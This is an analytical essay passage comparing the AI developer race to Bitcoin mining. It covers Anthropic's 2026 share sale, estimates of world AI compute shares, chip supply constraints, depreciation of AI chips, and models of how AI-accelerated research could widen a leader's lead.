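AI developers have never been limited to spending what they earn from AI. If they were, the one with the most revenue would have a large advantage. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the results of its first public share sale. The basic offer was 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion. The banks handling the sale took up an option on 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and earlier shareholders received the rest. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

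Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly seven times its third-quarter revenue and about 18 times the cash its operations produced in the first nine months of the year. MARA raised $7.6 billion over five years, the most of any miner in this comparison.

Before the sale, Anthropic had grown very differently from MARA. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of that, or its equivalent, on hand. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, noted with surprise that the company's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Anthropic paid its computing bills from revenue. This looks like the loop that OpenAI's finance chief described, and Anthropic is the clearest case so far.

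Anthropic rented chips that someone else had to buy first. Usually, a cloud company such as Microsoft pays for the chips and other equipment, which make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, and the AI developer pays to use them. Axios pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta can finance this from advertising, software and their other businesses. That money is outside capital in the AI race, like the money Cango brought into mining from car finance. So the cloud companies' capital spending paid for much of Anthropic's growth, though little of it appeared in Anthropic's accounts as investment.

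Tully counted seven contracts for this spending, worth $630 billion, with partners including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Google's commitment to host Anthropic's computing accounts for at least $121.3 billion, according to the updated prospectus. Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips itself and place them in data centres that other companies run, which will use far more of its own cash.

Under the share-growth equation, outside capital that goes to a rival dilutes an AI developer's share, as it did a miner's. Google uses profits from search advertising to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither can stop this by winning more AI customers. Chip suppliers also have a reason to fund several developers, since they do better with several strong customers than with one that can dictate prices. Nvidia bought shares in Anthropic, and in July it invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence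 and gave the company early access to its next chips.

Investors can also choose to back the leader, as they are doing in late 2026. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had found only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅. 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic更新招股书* that OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it was seeking, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic raised almost six times OpenAI's reduced target in one sale. Investors' support for the two companies changed along with the companies' growth. FutureSearch's comparisons imply that OpenAI had raised roughly $125 billion in its previous round.

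The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. A few very large companies don't need investors, several newcomers can raise a few billion dollars, and nobody else can raise as much as the current favourite. Mining investors had less reason to pick a favourite, because a machine earned the same for any miner. In AI, investors who expect one developer to win can make that more likely by funding it instead of its rivals. This would strengthen a leader while investors believed in it, and could speed up its decline if they stopped.

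A leader can also commit itself to more than its customers will pay for. By early November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for computing. Of this, $447.5 billion falls before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, which is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as partners finding finance, or comes with a right to withdraw. Anthropic must pay most of the rest whether or not it needs the capacity. It could survive a bad year or two with the proceeds of the share sale, but Bitmain also assumed the boom would continue when it ordered its chips for early 2018.

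## Chip supply and one AI developer's share of world compute

Anthropic has promised most of that $895 billion to suppliers of computing capacity, but factory output limits how many chips anyone can buy. While chips are scarce, a developer can raise its share of the world's compute only by outbidding other buyers. Shortages of mining machines usually ended within months, once foundries delivered the next orders. But AI chips have a longer supply chain, and parts of it take years to expand.

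### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures compute in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The last column shows each estimate as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide, a total taken from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

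| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers' shares add up to 38% if 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. That total is uncertain too, because buyers need time to install chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, and 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter. If it took two quarters, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers would have used 51% of them.

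OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. To convert this capacity into a chip estimate, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's data centres received the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia sold, after a short delay. It also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. A second method, which divides OpenAI's cloud spending by the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million.

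The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the first gives 384,000 and the second 506,000. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method but 3.2-fold by the second. The world's compute tripled, so OpenAI's share hardly rose by the second method.

The other estimates need more guesswork. Anthropic's starts from an OpenAI memo to investors that said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, so it relies on a competitor's opinion. A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is at least plausible. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that Google owned 5 million H100-equivalents, that 69% of them were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those. DeepMind's share of the running chips could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI.

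Probably more than half of the world's AI compute therefore served other purposes, such as choosing advertisements and videos, generating images, and running published models. A leading developer could bid for this compute, but owners have promised much of it to customers under long contracts. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

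### How many of the new chips a leader would need

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) calculates that the total stock has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose a developer has 10% of the stock and wants 30% a year later.

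1. Call the present stock 100 units. The developer has 10.
2. The stock grows 2.5-fold to 250, so factories add 150.
3. The developer needs 30% of 250, which is 75, so it must buy 65.
4. It must therefore buy 65 ÷ 150, or about 43%, of all new chips.

This assumes that nobody retires any chips. If every owner retired a fifth of its old ones and the stock still reached 250, the developer would need 39% of the new chips. Without retirements, the general rule is

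part of new chips needed = (growth × target share − present share) ÷ (growth − 1)

| Growth of the world's stock in the year | To go from 10% to 30% | To go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 70% | impossible |
| 2.5-fold | 43% | 77% |
| 4-fold | 37% | 63% |

Fast growth in world compute makes it easier to overtake others because most of next year's compute doesn't exist yet. But the developer in the example would have to expand its compute 7.5-fold in a year. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, from a much smaller base. A developer that grew fourfold would buy 20% of the new chips and end the year with 16% of the stock.

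Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview titled *Dylan Patel* that OpenAI and Anthropic would together control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He put their combined share of new compute at about 30% in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. The next table applies those figures to Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and assumes that the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold every year.

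| | Part of new compute the two developers take | Their combined share at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 18% |
| 2026 | 30% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 37% |
| 2028, if they take the same part as in 2027 | 45% | 42% |
| 2028, if they take 75% | 75% | 60% |

To hold more than half of the world's compute by the end of 2028, the two companies would have to take 59% of that year's new compute. Patel said they would need 70–80% to reach 100 gigawatts between them, but that this might be difficult. Even then, each would have only about 30% of the world's compute if they stayed equal in size. Patel forecasts that two companies, rather than one, will pull away from the rest.

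### What limits the supply

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed it data very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a single base. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging can delay production, and the finished chip also needs a data centre with enough power.

TSMC makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, recalled that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would take 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3 nm process, 6,000 from its 5 nm process and 170,000 memory wafers. He estimated that a factory able to supply a gigawatt of chips a year would cost about $6 billion, which is very little compared with what those chips could earn.

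When asked why the industry didn't simply build more factories, Dylan Patel said it would, but slowly. The most advanced processes need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML needs mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Zeiss had only recently accepted that it should prepare for about 100 machines a year by 2030. Patel thinks the suppliers furthest from the AI developers are the last to believe in the demand.

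Memory could run short sooner. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Until now, manufacturers could meet AI's demand partly by making fewer chips for phones and laptops. At 69%, little would be left to divert, and further growth in AI's supply would require new factories.

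Dylan Patel regards chip making as a tighter long-run limit than power, the more familiar worry, according to *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026), which summarises an earlier interview. Power can still decide where a data centre goes, and some American states have begun to restrict data centres. To estimate a data centre's total power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of its AI chips by 2.5 to allow for networking, cooling and other equipment.

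### Bidding against yourself

A large buyer's purchases raise the price it pays for chips. Suppose an AI developer planned to buy 30 units of chips at a price of 1 each but decides to buy 65. Other buyers will give up the extra 35 only if the price rises, say to 1.5. The developer's bill goes from 30 to 97.5, so the extra 35 units cost it 1.93 each, nearly twice the original price. If it had already signed contracts for the first 30 at the old price, the extra units would cost only 1.5 each.

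A large miner had the opposite problem, since each new machine lowered the income of its other machines. In both cases, expansion costs the largest competitor more than it costs a small one.

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Dylan Patel put the usual price of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt per year. He said that at that price, anyone selling access to a published model such as Moonshot's Kimi can earn more than the compute costs. Companies can therefore enter the market easily without a frontier model of their own, and their demand for compute helps keep up the price that the leading developers have to pay.

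However, the leaders earn more from each chip. Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, and expected it and OpenAI to use that advantage to outbid everyone else. A leader can also gain share by renting chips from a rival with a weaker model, which may earn more that way than by using the chips itself. SpaceX's AI business, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. Mining had no equivalent, because two owners with the same machine and power price earned the same amount and therefore neither had a reason to rent its machines to the other.

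The leaders have less room to raise their bids than Patel's figures suggest, because his $50 million refers only to chips that serve customers. He says developers use about 40% of their compute for that, so the average over all of a developer's compute is $20 million. Anthropic's accounts fit the lower figure better. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter and earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar spent. If all of that compute had cost 72% more, Anthropic would have had no revenue left for staff or other expenses.

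Patel thought the two developers might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute. If 40% of their compute serves customers, that part would have to earn $62.5 million per megawatt to cover the cost of all of it at the low end of his range. He considered revenue of $70–80 million per megawatt possible by the end of 2027, provided the developers could keep releasing their best models. A developer that holds a model back for safety reasons can't bid for chips with the revenue that model could have earned.

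Part of the gain would also go to companies that already have finished data centres. Most cloud companies sign up a customer before they build, because lenders want to see the contract. Meta and SpaceX can pay for construction before they have a customer, then either use the chips themselves or rent them out at the market price. By Patel's figures, SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt, well above the usual price.

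### Nvidia and Bitmain

Nvidia's position in AI compute resembles Bitmain's in Bitcoin mining. Stanford HAI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips, while Bitmain had about three quarters of the market for mining machines in 2017. Nvidia's gross margin was about 73% in the quarter to October 2025, compared with 48% in Bitmain's best full year. Both companies design chips that TSMC manufactures, and both have supplied nearly all the competitors in their respective races.

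Nvidia's position could last longer than Bitmain's high margins did. A mining machine's value collapsed whenever the coin's price fell or enough other machines started mining, while AI revenue has grown along with the number of chips. According to Kandek's summary, Nvidia also moved fastest to reserve scarce manufacturing capacity, which leaves less for new competitors.

No single miner mattered much to Bitmain, but AI developers are so large that Nvidia mentions one in its annual report. Nvidia writes that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting Nvidia chips through cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. A customer that large can bargain with Nvidia or pay to develop its own chip.

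Nvidia therefore has a reason to spread its chips among many customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was funding smaller cloud companies to create "a multipolar world". Nvidia's investments in Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence fit the same strategy.

Suppliers other than Nvidia can also raise their prices. Patel said that memory makers had raised theirs quickly and TSMC only slowly, so memory makers were now capturing much more of the value than TSMC. As in mining, a leading AI developer's revenue can attract competitors while enriching the companies that supply them all.

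### Developers with their own chips

Google differs most clearly from the mining case. It designs AI chips called TPUs with help from the chip company Broadcom, develops models that run on them, and sells chip capacity to its competitors. Bitmain also mined with its own machines, but it earned nearly all of its revenue from selling them. Google splits its AI compute about evenly between its cloud business and other uses.

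TPUs give Google a large cost advantage. SemiAnalysis estimated that an hour on a recent TPU costs 44% less than on a comparable Nvidia chip. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, and Epoch AI estimated that in total it pays less than half of what OpenAI pays for the same compute. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, a miner with half the costs of everyone else would hold half of the network, but DeepMind used only about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

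One reason is that Google sells many of its chips to a competitor. Anthropic ordered at least a million TPUs, a deal that SemiAnalysis reported before the two companies confirmed it. Like Bitmain, Google gains from a sale if the customer can earn more from a chip than Google can. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it keeps part of what Anthropic earns. The other reasons also apply to mining. Google can get only a limited number of chips made each year, and chips are only part of an AI developer's costs.

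Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026). Together they have the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. That is more compute than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Other developers now order through Broadcom as well. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* includes a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips in 2027, out of 10 gigawatts planned by 2029. OpenAI's first chip has already begun shipping, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The MarketBeat transcript also lists 3 gigawatts for Meta by the end of 2028. Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. Those 15 gigawatts are more than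 ten times the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Designing its own chip saves a developer money only if it needs enough chips to spread out the fixed design cost. This gives AI an economy of scale that ordinary miners did not have, because they could buy the best machine at about the same price as everybody else. Being able to switch chips also helps large buyers. SemiAnalysis argued that they gain from TPUs before using any, because Nvidia has to offer them better terms.

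An AI developer that designs its own chip still needs TSMC or another foundry to make it, and memory and packaging from the same few suppliers. Several of the largest developers now also depend on Broadcom. Custom chips can lower a developer's costs without adding much to the world's total supply, at least until new factories open.

### If a supplier withheld its chips

A chip supplier that competes with its customers could keep its chips for itself. Suppose two AI developers each hold 10 of the world's 100 units of compute, and each plans to get 30 of the 150 units that will be added over the next year. Each would end the year with 16% of the total. But if one developer makes half of the chips the other plans to get, and keeps those 15 units for itself, it would end the year with 22%, more than twice its rival's 10%.

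The rival could try to buy elsewhere, but in a shortage it would have to outbid other buyers. Anthropic has partly protected itself by using several suppliers. At the end of 2025, roughly half of its capacity, measured by power, came from Amazon's Trainium chips and the rest from Nvidia's and Google's. The planned increase in TPUs would make it more dependent on Google and Broadcom.

Withholding chips would also hurt Google, which would lose a very large customer, damage a company it partly owns and give other cloud customers a reason to leave. Contracts and competition law might hinder it too. Google would have most reason to withhold chips if it believed that a lead in AI was worth more than all the income it would lose. Nvidia, which sells chips but has no comparable business in AI models, has much less reason to favour one developer permanently.

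TSMC could do the most harm, because its factories also make nearly all the alternative chips. But it earns money from every chip designer and has nothing obvious to gain by making one of them dominant. A war or a government order could still cut off its customers.

American export controls on China are a partial example of what happens when suppliers withhold chips. Dylan Patel estimated that China's share of the world's new AI compute fell from 30–35% in 2022 to under 10% in 2026, though he thought American investors' greater willingness to fund start-ups also contributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the compute delivered since 2022 at about 10% and America's at 72%.

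Patel said the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance each had at most 100 to 200 megawatts, while Anthropic would have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. *Second Thoughts* put Chinese models only about eight months behind. A 25-fold advantage in compute has not produced a comparable lead in models, perhaps because Chinese developers can copy much of what works, but their shortage of compute has limited how many customers they can serve. Export controls have also given China more reason to build its own chip industry, and Patel thought it could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to perhaps 20 gigawatts of American chips.

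### How long an AI chip keeps its value

An early stockpile of chips is worth more if old chips stay useful. David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, argued in October 2025 that AI chips would lose value much as Bitcoin mining machines had. Nvidia had begun releasing a new generation every year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked that nobody would take the older Hopper chips, which include the H100, once their successors were shipping in volume. Meanwhile, Microsoft and Google had extended the assumed life of servers in their accounts from four years to six.

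Rosenthal considered a lender that has to sell a borrower's chips after one year. An accountant who spread the price evenly over five years would value them at 80% of their cost, but Rosenthal thought a buyer who knew better chips were coming might offer 20%. He also cited an Nvidia B200 that cost about $50,000 and rented for $2.80 an hour. Two years of continuous rental would bring in about $49,000, before electricity and other costs.

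Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, whom Rosenthal quotes, concluded that if accounts understate the cost of chips for three to six years, the large cloud companies and the developers they work with can sell AI below its true cost. By the time the cost appears in their accounts, customers may find it too hard to leave. Rosenthal agreed about the accounting but doubted that customers would gain enough from AI to pay full price later, even if they were locked in.

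Rental prices in 2026 have supported longer estimates of chips' useful lives. Rents for H100s had been falling, but *Second Thoughts* reported in the spring that they had begun to soar because there was enough demand to use every available chip, old or new. If chips earn good money for five or six years, the hidden subsidy that Kshirsagar described is smaller than he thought. But if supply caught up with demand, old chips would lose value, because customers would abandon the least efficient chips first.

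Rosenthal judged mining machines by whether they still covered their electricity costs, and AI chips do much better on that test. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.45 kilowatts. With 30% added for cooling, and power at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 15 cents an hour. In August 2025 an H100 rented for about $1.30 an hour on a long contract, so its rent could have fallen by nearly 90% before it stopped covering the power bill. In early December 2026, the better of Belov's two mining machines had a margin of only 15%.

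A chip can become obsolete sooner if a site has no spare power, because the owner has to remove old chips to run new ones. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s on less than 1.5 times the power of one H100, so an owner who replaces H100s with GB200s gets about 75% more computing from the same site. If chips are the tightest limit instead, owners have reason to run both.

A developer with 30% of the world's compute would lose share if it stopped buying chips while others kept buying, even if no chip ever wore out.

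| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Its share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 12% | 5% |
| 1.5-fold | 20% | 13% |
| 1.2-fold | 25% | 21% |

At the present pace of growth, a chip stockpile's share of world compute shrinks almost as quickly as a miner's share of hashrate did in the boom years. A stockpile would matter far more if growth slowed while one developer was ahead. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow within a few years, because once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can't keep growing fourfold a year unless total spending on chips and data centres more than doubles each year. If chips also lasted six years, rivals would need a long time to catch up by buying new ones.

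For now, long contracts at old prices are probably worth more than old chips. A developer that fixed its rent before prices rose 30% pays 23% less than one that signs today. *Second Thoughts* cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic by the spring of 2026, and suggests this could become an important advantage. Anthropic has since signed many more contracts. If rents fall, these contracts will leave both developers paying more than a newcomer.

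## When compute speeds up its owner's own research

A stockpile of AI chips becomes a smaller share of the world's compute as others buy newer chips, but its owner can also use it to find better software, which gets more out of every chip the owner has or later buys. A higher hashrate earns a Bitcoin miner more money, but the trillions of guesses its machines make each second don't help engineers design the next chip.

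AI developers use their chips to test training methods and to run models that write the code for those tests. No other difference from mining weakens the comparison more, because success in this race could make the winner faster at the next stage. A developer pulls away when its share of effective compute rises, which could happen through better software alone, without a larger share of the chips. Whether it does depends on how much faster the developer improves than its rivals, and on how soon they learn what it knows.

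### How large a lead in software can get

The model here is an illustration, not a published result. The gap is the leader's software efficiency divided by a rival's, so a leader that gets twice as much out of each chip as its rival has a gap of 2.

1. Suppose the leader's own research improves its software sixfold a year and the rival's research improves its software fourfold. If neither learned from the other, the gap would grow by half every year (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5).
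2. The rival also copies, hires and rediscovers, and its catch-up rate is the speed at which this closes the gap. The model measures gaps on a log scale, so closing half of a fourfold gap leaves a twofold gap.
3. A larger gap leaves the rival more to copy. The gap therefore stops growing at the point where a year's copying cancels a year's difference in research:

log of settled gap = (log of leader's yearly improvement − log of rival's) ÷ catch-up rate

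With natural logs, the catch-up rate is 0.69 divided by the number of years it takes to close half the gap. The gap settles near 1.3 if that takes six months and near 3.2 if it takes two years.

A settled gap in software raises the leader's share of effective compute only once. If everyone else's software matched the rival's, a developer with 10% of the world's compute would have 13% of effective compute at a gap of 1.3 and 26% at a gap of 3.2. It would have to buy more chips to raise its share further.

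Now suppose a wider gap speeds up the leader, because better models make its researchers more productive. In the last two columns of the table, each doubling of the gap raises the leader's yearly gain on its rival (1.5 at the start) by 15% in one and 41% in the other.

| Time rivals take to close half the gap | Settled gap, no feedback | 15% per doubling | 41% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
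| One year | 1.8 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Two years | 3.2 | 16 | No limit |

In the bottom right cell, a larger gap speeds up the leader more than it helps the rival catch up, so no stable gap exists and the leader pulls away, slowly at first. Starting from equality, the gap would be 2.6 after two years and 21 after five, compared with 1.8 and 2.6 without feedback. During the first two years, an observer could easily mistake this for an ordinary lead.

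### How fast software improves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so they first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They then compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama. Models in a family share a training recipe, so the comparison shows how much ability extra compute adds when the software stays the same. The researchers attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better software.

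Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that software improvements cut the compute needed about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of this uncertainty arises because the estimated benefit of more compute differs between the Llama families. Using Llama 2 gives a reduction of about fourfold a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. When they tracked the models with the most efficient software instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold.

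None of these figures isolates the rate of progress from one developer's own research, because each developer also uses ideas from others. The model depends on the difference between the leader's own rate and a rival's, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from algorithms. He also called compute an important basis for AI research. On the same day, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan, published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining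 loss measures how well a model compresses text before its later training. It has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but either more compute or better software can lower it.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a leading developer. One H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take 2.9 million days to complete it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so its whole fleet could complete the run in two and a half days. A Chinese developer with 100 megawatts of comparable chips would need about eight weeks.

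Many rivals could therefore afford to train such a model if they knew how. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called this bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that "most" does not rule out the very strongest models having used more. Even so, finding the recipe must take far more compute than following it, so the developer that finds it has an advantage only while the recipe stays secret.

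### How much AI speeds up the research

The best evidence on feedback comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its staff studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They had access to data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

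*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the estimate a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Adding other developers' models lowers the speed-up to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR has two explanations. Earlier models from other developers may have been better tuned to these tests, in which case 1.4 is too low. Or Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and such catching up keeps the gaps between developers small.

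METR also found that AI mainly helps researchers and can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But AI's abilities are growing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic had good reason to expand this compute in step with its researchers' productivity, and that counting it brings AI's part of the speed-up below half. The argument uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

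software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. To double the pace without extra compute, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported twelvefold productivity gains, according to *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026). By the formula, that would make progress nearly four times as fast, about twice what METR found. The staff may overestimate their gains, or experiments may hold them back more than the formula allows. O'Shei favours the second explanation. A team can now write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for cluster time to run it.

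Writing code is also only one part of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, reasoned that if the other parts are a strict bottleneck and took half of researchers' time before AI, even instant coding could at most double their output. *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared before METR's report, made a similar calculation for all of AI progress, putting the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times overall.

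METR's result was higher than forecasts of this kind, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra also calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The arguments about experiments and bottlenecks are reasons to doubt that the acceleration will compound so smoothly.

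Slow experiments make a runaway through software alone less likely, but they don't help a developer with few chips. If progress depends on trying many ideas, the developer with the most compute can try the most. By the formula, a leader with the same research labour as its rival and 1.8 times the compute for experiments makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If the rival improves fourfold a year, the leader improves sixfold.

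### Explosions with and without a winner

The feedback would be much stronger if AI did all of the research. Software that is twice as efficient would then supply twice as much research labour from the same chips. A leader improving sixfold a year would go on to improve nearly fourteenfold under the formula. That raises its yearly gain on a rival by a factor of 2.3, far more than the 41% in the table. However, the leader would also be looking for harder discoveries, which could cancel much or all of the gain.

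Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how researchers at Forethought and elsewhere weigh these two effects. They estimate a number called *r*:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even though the number of chips stays the same. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

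Past progress may make r look too high because many improvements help more as training runs grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the previous design increased with scale. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient when researchers discover it, and four times as efficient once training runs are a thousand times larger. In an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, training runs would hardly grow, so most of that benefit would never arrive.

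Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Even so, it could matter. In another invented example, a company would normally measure a year's efficiency gain as 3.3-fold, but the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. If research inputs tripled in the same year, the correction would lower r from 1.1 to 0.83, taking it below the threshold. Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the matter.

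Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) take the opposite view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, progress in algorithms comes from investment in compute, so an explosion through software alone is impossible. They assume this link, however, and past data can't easily test it because compute and algorithms have improved together. Ho and colleagues note that this makes their effects hard to separate.

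Every developer could have an explosion, so there need not be a single winner. But accelerating growth turns a small head start into a large gap, which is the core of Forethought's argument that one actor might outgrow the rest of the world.

Suppose a leader is twice as efficient as its rival, and both improve along the same path without copying each other. The leader's next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The rival needs just over six months to reach the leader's starting point, so it stays that far behind. After five doublings, the leader is nearly 6 times as efficient as the rival, and after ten it is about 40 times as efficient. If every doubling took five months, the leader would stay twice as efficient.

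Gan's model of the AI race describes a similar path, from AI automating engineering to AI surpassing human scientists in every field. At the end of the path, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. In Gan's calibrated example, a developer at full speed takes 18 months, and one with half the research compute finishes just four months later. But by the model's formulas, the slower developer has covered only 44% of the path when the leader finishes.

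Four months might be enough to secure a lasting lead if the leader uses them to win customers, sign contracts for chips or move further ahead. But rivals could copy its methods in the meantime, which Forethought considered the main obstacle to a lasting lead.

AI could also help its owner design better chips, but that feedback would be slower. A developer can use new software on the day it works, while a new chip design takes months to go through a foundry and has to compete with other designs for scarce capacity.

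### How soon rivals learn what the leader knows

If the leader improves sixfold a year, a rival's two-month delay amounts to a gap of 1.35, and an eight-month delay to a gap of 3.3. These are almost exactly the settled gaps of 1.3 and 3.2 in the simple model without feedback.

The leading American developers look more like the first case. In late 2025, the top ten models were within about four months' progress of each other by Ho and colleagues' measure. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts described the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as too close to call.

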